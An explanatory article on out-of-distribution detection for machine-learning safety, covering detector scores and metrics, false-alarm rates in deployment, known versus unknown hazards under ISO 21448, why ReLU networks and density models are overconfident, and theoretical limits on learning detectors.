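# Why out-of-distribution detection matters for safe deployment under attack and in unknown environments

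## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what it can miss

An out-of-distribution detector runs beside a machine-learning system and flags inputs unlike those the developers trained and tested the system on. After an alarm, the system can switch to a fallback, such as refusing to answer, slowing down or calling a person. Detectors are useful in medical imaging, driverless cars, malware filtering and other areas where a confident wrong answer does damage. Statisticians have looked for outliers in data for decades, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the deep-learning version surprisingly new. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who also set the pattern for testing these detectors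 in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

### Why a classifier needs a check

A neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs computes one number for each class and returns the class with the larger number. Given a photograph of an airplane, it still returns "cat" or "dog", because it has no third output. It may even do so with high confidence, which means only that it assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Li and colleagues explain that this happens because training rewards the network for features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may show one of those features strongly while looking like neither animal.

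This does little harm during development. Developers usually set aside part of their own data for testing, so every test photograph shows a cat or a dog and was taken in much the same conditions as the training photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and operation all draw on the same distribution of data. After release, developers no longer choose the inputs. A user may upload the wrong file, a lens may get dirty, or a hospital may buy a scanner from a different maker. Hendrycks and Gimpel worried that a diagnostic model might keep returning confident labels for difficult cases when it should pass them to a doctor.

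An obvious fix is to add a class called "neither". This helps with the kinds of examples developers put into it, but they can't collect examples of everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. Li and colleagues considered this fix and several others, including larger models and more data, and concluded that none of them addresses the underlying mismatch.

### Which inputs count as out of distribution

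An in-distribution (ID) input is the kind of input the developers trained and tested the system on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or condition. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, like the airplane. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance or setting has changed, as with a cat in fog or photographed with a new camera. A covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but not p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input.

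Hodge and colleagues list common causes of out-of-distribution inputs. Covariate shift can come from a blurring camera, heavier rain than the designers planned for, or a car designed for American roads being imported into Britain. Training data can also lack whole classes because examples were too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. This is a problem because safety checks exist largely for dangerous and rare events.

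The right response differs between the two shifts. Neither "cat" nor "dog" is a correct label for an airplane, so the detector should flag it. A cat in fog is still a cat, and if the classifier labels it correctly, flagging it rejects a correct answer. Researchers have not agreed on what a detector should do in such cases. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that puts many detectors through the same tests, includes a "full-spectrum" setting, where a detector should accept familiar classes under changed conditions and still flag new classes. All the approaches evaluated did poorly in this setting. By contrast, in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, which deals with medical images, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) count a photograph of a skin lesion as OOD if it has ink marks, even though the lesion belongs to a known class, because such marks make the classifier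 less accurate. They also point out that nobody can fix an absolute boundary beforehand, since doing so would presuppose a perfect detector. The people deploying the system have to decide where the boundary lies for their application.

Researchers also distinguish between near and far OOD inputs. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's earlier version, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. If the training set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, similar photographs of other classes are near and pictures of house numbers are far. Other researchers use "near" loosely for whatever is hard to detect. Inputs that are near in one sense are usually near in the other, but the exceptions matter for safety.

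### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a score, higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and flag the input if its score falls below a threshold. Many of the scores use numbers that the network already computes. Researchers call a detector "post-hoc" if it can be added to a trained network without retraining.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability a network gives to any class. Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and horses outputs 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph. These raw outputs, one per class, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. Here the three exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. "Cat" gets the highest probability, 148.4 / 158.5, or about 0.94, so the photograph's score is 0.94.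 A less clear photograph with logits 2, 1.5 and 1 scores 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the first photograph and flags the second.

Engineers can conveniently set the threshold from ID data alone. They run the detector on ID inputs held back from training and pick the value that accepts, say, 95% of them. Because this method uses no OOD examples, it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many OOD inputs the detector will accept.

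The maximum softmax probability measures how clearly one trained class beats the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. Li and colleagues describe two kinds of error that result. An ordinary but ambiguous photograph, such as one of a dog that looks like a cat, gets a low score and sets off a false alarm. An image of an airplane, from outside the trained classes, gets a high score and goes undetected if it happens to resemble one of them. Networks can also return very high confidence for inputs far from anything in their training data.

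*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that uses the same logits but skips the division. In the basic version, the energy of an input is E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K), where f₁ to f_K are the logits, and the detector uses −E(x) as its score. For the logits 5, 2 and 1, the score is the logarithm of 158.5, or 5.07. A photograph with logits 9, 6 and 5 again has a maximum softmax probability of 0.94, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, but its energy score is 9.07. The overall level of the logits is informative because training tends to lower the energy of the training examples, but the division in softmax cancels that level out. In a real example from the paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19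 and 7.11.

Distance scores use the network's features, the long list of numbers that represents each input just before the logits. Inputs of one class tend to have similar features and so cluster together. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the two common variants. One takes the distance from the new input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, describes each class by a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far and in which directions the features ordinarily vary. Its score is −min_c (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ, the negative of the squared distance from the new input's features z to the nearest class. The factor Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in a direction where the training data vary a lot.

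Feature distances help only if out-of-distribution inputs have different features from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random image of a trained class above a random dog only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Switching to a softmax or energy score does not fix this failure, because both use logits, which the network computes from the same features.

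### Two ways to measure a detector

That 54% is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. If three ID inputs score 0.99, 0.94 and 0.70 and two OOD inputs score 0.90 and 0.51, the ID input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

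AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so a score can be badly misleading as a probability and still work quite well as a detector. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. The scores separated new data from training data less well when the two were similar. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% against tweets and 61% against blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style.

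The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. "FPR" stands for "false positive rate", which can confuse newcomers because "positive" here means "accepted as in-distribution". A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector missed, not a false alarm.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many OOD inputs. On six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.9% for the softmax score, but its average FPR95 was 51%, so about half of the OOD inputs passed. The energy score raised the average AUROC by only about one percentage point but cut the FPR95 to 33%. On images of textures, the energy score let fewer OOD inputs through than softmax did (53% against 59%), yet its AUROC was about three points lower. When the team retrained the network with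 a large set of miscellaneous images as examples of "not these classes", the average FPR95 fell to 3.3%. This gain depends on how closely the miscellaneous images resemble the OOD inputs that the detector later encounters.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Neither measure accounts for how often OOD inputs occur. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other, as is normal for a deployed service.

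Suppose a service handles one million inputs a day, and 100 of them are OOD. The engineers set the detector to accept 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR95 is 45%, between the softmax and energy averages above. The detector catches 55 of the OOD inputs and misses 45. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 ID inputs, raising about 50,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 910 is for an OOD input. At a minute per alarm, checking them all would take more than 100 people a full working day, every day.

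A better score would not reduce the number of false alarms. A detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs at the same threshold would still produce 50,000 of them, and only about one alarm in 500 would be real. The false alarms come from accepting only 95% of ID inputs, a convention for comparing detectors in research papers that few services of this kind could tolerate. The engineers could accept 99.9% instead, which would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 a day. But lowering the threshold also lets more OOD inputs through, and the FPR95 does not measure how many more.

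The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Asking a user to retake a photograph is a minor inconvenience, but braking hard on a motorway can be dangerous. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, warns that frequent false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns or train operators to disregard alerts. In the example above, an operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 909 times out of 910.

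Engineers can instead monitor the whole stream of inputs and raise an alarm when recent scores stop resembling a reference sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such a monitor on classifiers that screen text for harmful content. With a window of 100 scores, it detected 87% of the artificial shifts without also raising an alarm on matching streams that had no shift, and detection took about 40 steps on average. Most of those shifts were drastic, replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. Such a monitor could do little to catch 100 stray inputs scattered through a million, since most windows would contain none of them. The tested monitor's false-alarm rate also rose 5.4-fold under the mixed traffic of a real service, unless engineers recalibrated it on similar traffic. Operators who set a threshold on uniform data should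 expect a similar increase, because the "ordinary" inputs used for calibration are usually less varied than those in daily use.

### Known and unknown threats

A detector's test results measure its performance on the OOD inputs collected for the test. *OpenOOD* describes the standard method, which treats one dataset as in-distribution and several unrelated datasets as OOD. For safety, the inputs nobody thought to collect matter at least as much. Known threats are kinds of failure or attack that the designers foresaw and could test for, while unknown threats are those they did not foresee when they designed and tested the system.

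Car makers have a developed vocabulary for this. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the international standard numbered ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The camera works and the software runs as its authors wrote it, yet the car misreads the road, perhaps because the conditions exceed what its perception can handle. ISO notes that such causes are especially relevant to machine learning. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise how the standard sorts every relevant driving scenario into one of four areas:

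- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

Making a car safe then means moving scenarios from one area to another. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and mitigating it moves it from hazardous to safe. For the hazards still unknown, the standard calls for statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues caution that in the diagram usually used to show the four areas, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that is common and deadly can pose more risk than thousands of harmless ones.

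Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap with unknown and hazardous ones, but the two categories are not the same. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) comes close to equating them, giving samples outside the training distribution as its example of the unsafe and unknown. But designers may foresee snow and have no pictures of it to train on, which makes snow a known threat that is also OOD. An input can also lie within the training distribution and still produce an unexpected error because the network failed to learn part of its task. Even a detector that correctly flags every OOD input will let that one pass. Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who treat "in-distribution" as a synonym for "safe", and observe that autonomous systems can handle unfamiliar situations without harm, so an OOD input is not necessarily dangerous either.

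*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the standard for assuming that engineers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. It also calls for requiring an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is approved to operate. An OOD detector with a fallback could be one way to meet that requirement. The standard does require field monitoring once cars are on the road, but this collects evidence for the next version and does little for a car that has just encountered something strange.

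### Accidents and attacks

A detector has to score every input it receives, whether the input is unusual by accident, like a foggy image, or because someone altered it. ISO, however, covers the two cases in separate standards, which may be a sensible way to divide work between committees. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a vehicle's intended use, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

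The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because accidents occur at some rate that doesn't depend on how the system was tested. Fog, for example, comes on some share of days, and its thickness doesn't change with the conditions in which engineers tested their car. This makes it possible to gather statistical evidence about unknown scenarios. But an attacker chooses inputs on which the system fails, so a failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary cases can occur every time.

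Even an unskilled attacker gains a lot from being able to try again. The detector in the example misses 45% of OOD inputs, so a single accidental input has a 45% chance of getting past it. Someone who can submit five different OOD inputs without penalty has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. This attacker doesn't need to compute anything or have access to the model.

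More capable attackers compute a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, which a person may not notice. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, classify it as a covariate shift because the content stays the same, and distinguish it from fog or a new camera by the malicious intent behind it. An attacker can aim the perturbation at the classifier or at the detector. Against the detector, it can make an OOD input pass as ordinary or make an ordinary input trigger the alarm. False alarms are useful to an attacker because they can overwhelm an operator, like the one with 50,000 alarms to read.

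Combining the two distinctions gives four situations.

| | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Known threat | Fog of a density that the designers listed and tested | An image doctored with a published attack that the designers tried on their own system |
| Unknown threat | A new type of obstacle in the path of a warehouse robot | A malicious file built on a technique that no defender has seen before |

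The entries change over time. Once someone publishes the new malware technique, it becomes a known threat that defenders can test for. The attackers will have read the same publication and have good reason to switch to another technique.

### The safety argument

The case for OOD detection as a safety measure, and the main worry about it, fit into four steps.

1. Testing covers only the cases that developers foresaw.
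2. Deployment brings other cases.
3. Developers add an OOD detector to cover the gap.
4. If they validate the detector only on foreseen cases, the gap stays open, and the good test results give people false assurance.

The first two steps have broad support. Hodge and colleagues hold that developers can neither fully specify the data of an open environment at design time nor test it exhaustively. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) makes a similar point about verification before deployment, and includes attacks among the things that verification cannot anticipate. The main disagreement is over how large a gap remains after diligent work. An engineer who trusts the process in ISO 21448 can argue that enough driving and statistics will make unknown hazards rare. This argument is reasonable for accidents in a fairly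 stable environment, but much weaker against an adversary who deliberately looks for the rare cases.

Li and colleagues criticize step three. A detector that uses the classifier's own logits or features depends on what the classifier learned, and the classifier learned only to separate its trained classes. In their view, the detector therefore misses some of the inputs on which the classifier needs help. Defenders of these methods can argue that they catch a good share of OOD inputs on many benchmarks, and that catching 55 out of 100 is better than catching none. This is true as long as nobody relaxes another precaution because of the detector. Hodge and colleagues have noticed a tendency in the field to treat good metrics as a guarantee of safety, and that kind of reliance would undo the benefit.

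The fourth step is the empirical claim that success on one kind of OOD input is weak evidence of success on another. In a study of ink marks on skin photographs, Anthony and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though the lesions were reddish and black ink looks less like them. They checked the effect by digitally recolouring the colour charts that appear in some photographs, and found significant drops in performance for most of the 40 detection methods they tried. They attribute the effect to the factor Σ⁻¹, which makes the score discount differences along directions in which the training features vary widely. Colour differences lie largely along those directions. A clinic that validated this detector on photographs with red pen marks would overestimate its ability to detect black ones.

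Li and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result by selecting the 32 feature directions that best separated the training images from one OOD dataset. The Mahalanobis score then performed better on that dataset but significantly worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Tuning a detector on known threats can therefore make it worse at detecting others, so the wrong kind of extra validation may do harm.

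Testers can partly address this problem by holding back whole families of anomalies while they build and tune the detector, and using them only for the final evaluation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* recommends this, and its own results show why strict testing matters, since a quick pilot suggested an AUROC gain ten times larger than the one found in the main evaluation. If detectors kept their performance on held-out families, step four would be much weaker. Even then, testers can only hold out families that somebody has thought of and collected, and a deliberate attacker may use others.

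## Why a network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data

Engineers can predict some failures without collecting any out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because they follow from how neural networks compute their outputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied ReLU networks, one of the most widely used kinds. They proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network give an answer with nearly 100% confidence, even though the resulting input is far from anything in the training data.

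### How confidence grows with distance

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies this function. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one logit per class. Many image classifiers fit this description, since convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling use only these operations.

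For a given input, every unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class and a is a list of constants. Because a network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns, they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

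Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a line that has left a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From there on V and a are fixed, and the logit of class k is

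f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let k be the class for which v_k · x is largest. Its lead over any other class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays constant, so the lead grows without limit. The softmax confidence in class k is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), with one term in the sum for each other class. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

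A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let the hidden units be h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2), and let the cat logit be h₁ and the dog logit 2h₂. The table shows what happens to the input (1, 1) as α grows.

| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | cat | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | cat | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | tie | 50% |
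| 10 | 10 | 16 | dog | 99.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 36 | dog | 99.99999% |

The second unit switches on just after α = 2, which is the last change of region. After that, the dog logit rises twice as fast as the cat logit, and the network predicts "dog" with increasing confidence.

The theorem has two conditions, which the same small network illustrates. First, no region may have two identical rows in V. If the starting point is (−1, −1), both hidden units stay off, both rows are zero, and the confidence remains 50% at any distance. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and it would exempt only the inputs in that region. Second, the result holds for "almost any" x, which excludes directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. From (2, 1), the cat logit is 2α and the dog logit soon becomes 2α − 4, so the lead stays at 4 and the confidence at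 98%. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing a tie.

Adjusting the scores afterwards does not help. Some detectors divide all the logits by a constant, called a temperature, before applying softmax, but dividing by 10 or 1,000 does not stop the largest logit's lead from growing without limit. The energy score also fails in the example, rising from 1.3 at α = 1 to 36 at α = 20, so the most distant input looks the most ordinary.

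The theorem applies directly only to inputs that can be multiplied without limit, and image pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how strong the effect is in images. They generated images of random noise and looked for the smallest multiplier that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the multiplied images exceeded the permitted pixel range, so the team clipped their pixels back to it. On all four datasets they tried, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

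### Two repairs for distant inputs

Radial basis function networks, an older design, do become uncertain far from their training data. They compute their logits from the distance between the input and each training example. Each example contributes less as the input moves away from it, so the probabilities even out across the classes when the input is far from every example. Hein and colleagues called getting the same guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem, and offered a training method as a partial remedy.

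Their method adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees them. It searches slightly altered versions of each noise image for the one that gets the highest confidence, and trains on that version. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence from 82.5% to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and from 80% to 26% on pictures of house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, was 76% with or without the new training. The theorem also still held, as the retrained network reached 99.9% confidence on noise multiplied by a large enough number, though the median multiplier needed rose from 8 to 45.

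Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, found a repair with a proof, at least for two classes. Ordinary training settles on a single value for each weight. Their method replaces the last layer's weights with a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and averages the predictions over it. If φ stands for the features entering the last layer, the averaged logit is approximately

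z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

As the features grow, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so z levels off. For a single feature whose weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the ordinary network is 99.995% confident at φ = 10, while the averaged one is 83% confident and never gets much higher. Engineers can add this averaging to a trained network without retraining it, and accuracy stays the same because the predicted class does not change.

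However, the ceiling depends on the variance. Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 83% to 99.99999%, which is too high to be useful as a warning. The variance normally shrinks as training data accumulate, because more data determine the weights more precisely. Li and colleagues tested this kind of last-layer averaging on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that OOD detection got worse as they added training data, approaching the performance of the ordinary network. They object to the whole approach because, with unlimited training data, the uncertainty about the weights would vanish but OOD inputs would still exist. Engineers can keep the variance high by assuming wider uncertainty at the start, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that this also lowers the confidence on ordinary inputs.

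### Density models that preferred house numbers

Instead of relying on a classifier, engineers could estimate p(x), the density of the inputs, and flag low-density inputs. Researchers had suggested this by 1994, and many expected generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, to do it well. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and were surprised by the result.

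"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared the likelihoods it assigned to held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Glow transforms an image through a series of reversible steps, so the exact density it assigns to any image can be calculated. The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower numbers mean higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few odd images. A detector that flagged low-likelihood images would have rejected the photographs more readily than the house numbers.

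Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way. So did a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so the effect did not run in both directions.

One explanation is that the house numbers are simpler images. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the pixel values of SVHN and CIFAR-10 and found similar averages but less variation in SVHN, which in their phrase "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Using an approximation, they predicted that a restricted version of Glow would give SVHN the higher likelihood whatever values the model's parameters took. The explanation also implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and it did when the team greyed the images. Images of a single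 colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Likelihood in bits can also be read as the length of the shortest code for an image under the model, and a plain image needs a shorter code than a busy one. To correct for this, Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2019 to compress each image with an ordinary image compressor and subtract the file size from the model's code length, so that plain images no longer had an advantage.

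Another explanation is that when an input consists of thousands of numbers, the inputs with the highest probability density may almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times more probable than any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet it will almost certainly never occur, because there are so many sequences with roughly 600 heads that together they hold practically all the probability. Statisticians call these sequences the typical set. A flat grey image may similarly have a higher density than any photograph but almost no chance of appearing in a sample of photographs. Nalisnick and several of the same co-authors followed this up in 2019 with a test that flags data with unusually high or unusually low likelihood.

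Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the likelihood gap, and stopping training early would not have closed it, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Nalisnick and colleagues mention two more promising attempts. Choi and Jang trained an ensemble of models and used a criterion other than plain likelihood, while Hendrycks and colleagues showed the model outliers during training. These results suggest that generative models hold useful information about OOD inputs, but that raw density is a poor way to extract it.

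Li and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfect density model would measure the wrong thing. In their one-dimensional example, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, so a detector using it gives them the same score, although −2 is almost certainly ordinary and 2 probably isn't. This detector's AUROC is about 86%, and treating larger numbers as more suspicious raises it to 92%. A density model can approximate that rule only if its mean is far below 0, in which case it describes the ordinary data very poorly.

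They found the same conflict in real image features, where deliberately making a density model less accurate improved its detection. They argue that typicality does not resolve this conflict, because its several definitions lead to very different detectors and the choice among them can be arbitrary. By Bayes' rule, the useful quantity is the ratio of p(x|OOD) to p(x). The numerator requires an assumption about what OOD inputs look like, which ordinary training data cannot provide.

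### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues make a similar argument about detectors that use a trained classifier. They expect these detectors to make errors that no better formula can remove, because neither the classifier's logits nor its features directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution.

To estimate how many, they took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of a particular OOD set. This "oracle" had an unfair advantage, because a real detector never has OOD examples of exactly the right kind to learn from. It still made mistakes on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes. Even with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. The paper calls this error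 irreducible, which is a little strong, because the oracle was linear and used only the features just before the logits. A more flexible method, or one that also used earlier layers, might recover some of the loss.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the confidence-based scores reached an AUROC of about 60%. The networks were also about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary photographs, and detection was close to chance. The team also tested a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another with 96% accuracy. On sentence pairs from two other datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pairs also accepted more than 95% and 92% of the new ones, which is about as good as accepting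 95% of all pairs at random.

Training a network on examples from outside its classes had mixed results. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of neither. It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A related method, called outlier exposure, keeps the original classes and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of miscellaneous images. This improved detection on most of the new classes tested. However, it also made the network over 10% less accurate on familiar classes under changed conditions, a loss that could outweigh the gain for a car driving in fog.

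A good reply to this argument is that a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually tracks the right one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports high AUROCs for several standard detectors, including energy and Mahalanobis scores, across many kinds of OOD input to CIFAR-10 networks. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), a method called ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, reached an AUROC of about 95% when an ImageNet network had to reject nature photographs from another collection, but only about 73% on SSB-hard, a set of classes that resemble ImageNet's own. The reply is therefore strong for inputs that look very different from the training data and much weaker for those that look similar.

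One can also argue that an alarm should predict mistakes, since an operator often cares less about where an input came from than about whether the system will get it wrong. If a photograph shows both a desk and a chair and the network assigns neither label confidently, it is reasonable to ask a person, and it seems pedantic to call the alarm an error because the photograph is in-distribution. Likewise, one of the two language datasets, SNLI, uses the same task and labels as the training data, so accepting its sentence pairs may be correct if the model still answers them well. This argument does not excuse a network that confidently labels an airplane as a cat, because the label is certainly wrong and an operator can't detect the error from the network's confidence.

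### What ordinary data alone can teach a detector

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether any method can succeed when developers have no OOD data. It considers a set of possible situations, each with a distribution of ordinary inputs and a distribution of OOD inputs. A training method receives n ordinary examples and no OOD examples. Detection is learnable if some method's expected error in every situation is within ε(n) of the lowest error that any available detector could achieve there, where ε(n) is the same for all situations and shrinks to zero as n grows.

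The error counts both kinds of mistake. If a share α of the inputs in use is OOD, it is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the error on ordinary inputs and R_out the share of OOD inputs missed. Developers do not know α in advance.

Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable when there is no restriction on the situations a detector may face. The obstacle is overlap between ordinary and OOD inputs. Suppose a fifth of the ordinary inputs and a fifth of the OOD inputs look exactly alike, and everything else is easy to separate. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts the ambiguous inputs has a total error of 2%, and one that flags them has an error of 18%. If 90% are OOD, the figures are reversed. The training data look the same in both cases, so no method can learn which choice to make.

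Fang and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, detectors of limited flexibility (technically, finite VC dimension) cannot be guaranteed to learn OOD detection even when ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap. In ordinary classification, limited flexibility normally guarantees that learning is possible. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so switching to that measure of success does not avoid the problem.

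Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and explained it more simply. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples are consistent with either ordinary or OOD inputs in those gaps. Making the detector more or less flexible makes no difference. They proved that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where ordinary and OOD inputs don't overlap, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If one input in ten is OOD, this bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error for a detector that accepts everything.

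Whether OOD detection is learnable depends on assumptions about the data. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable when ordinary and OOD data do not overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images even at the small size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee has little practical value. A more useful result covers a finite list of possible ordinary distributions, as when developers work with a few known datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ordinary distribution, a single detector can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error simultaneously on that distribution and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

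Garov and Chaudhuri found that a guaranteed gap between ordinary and OOD inputs is also enough. Suppose every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, because every OOD input is more than τ from every training example. As examples accumulate, the balls cover more and more of the ordinary inputs. If the ordinary inputs also fit within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri got similar results without a fixed gap by assuming that the density of ordinary or OOD inputs cannot change too abruptly.

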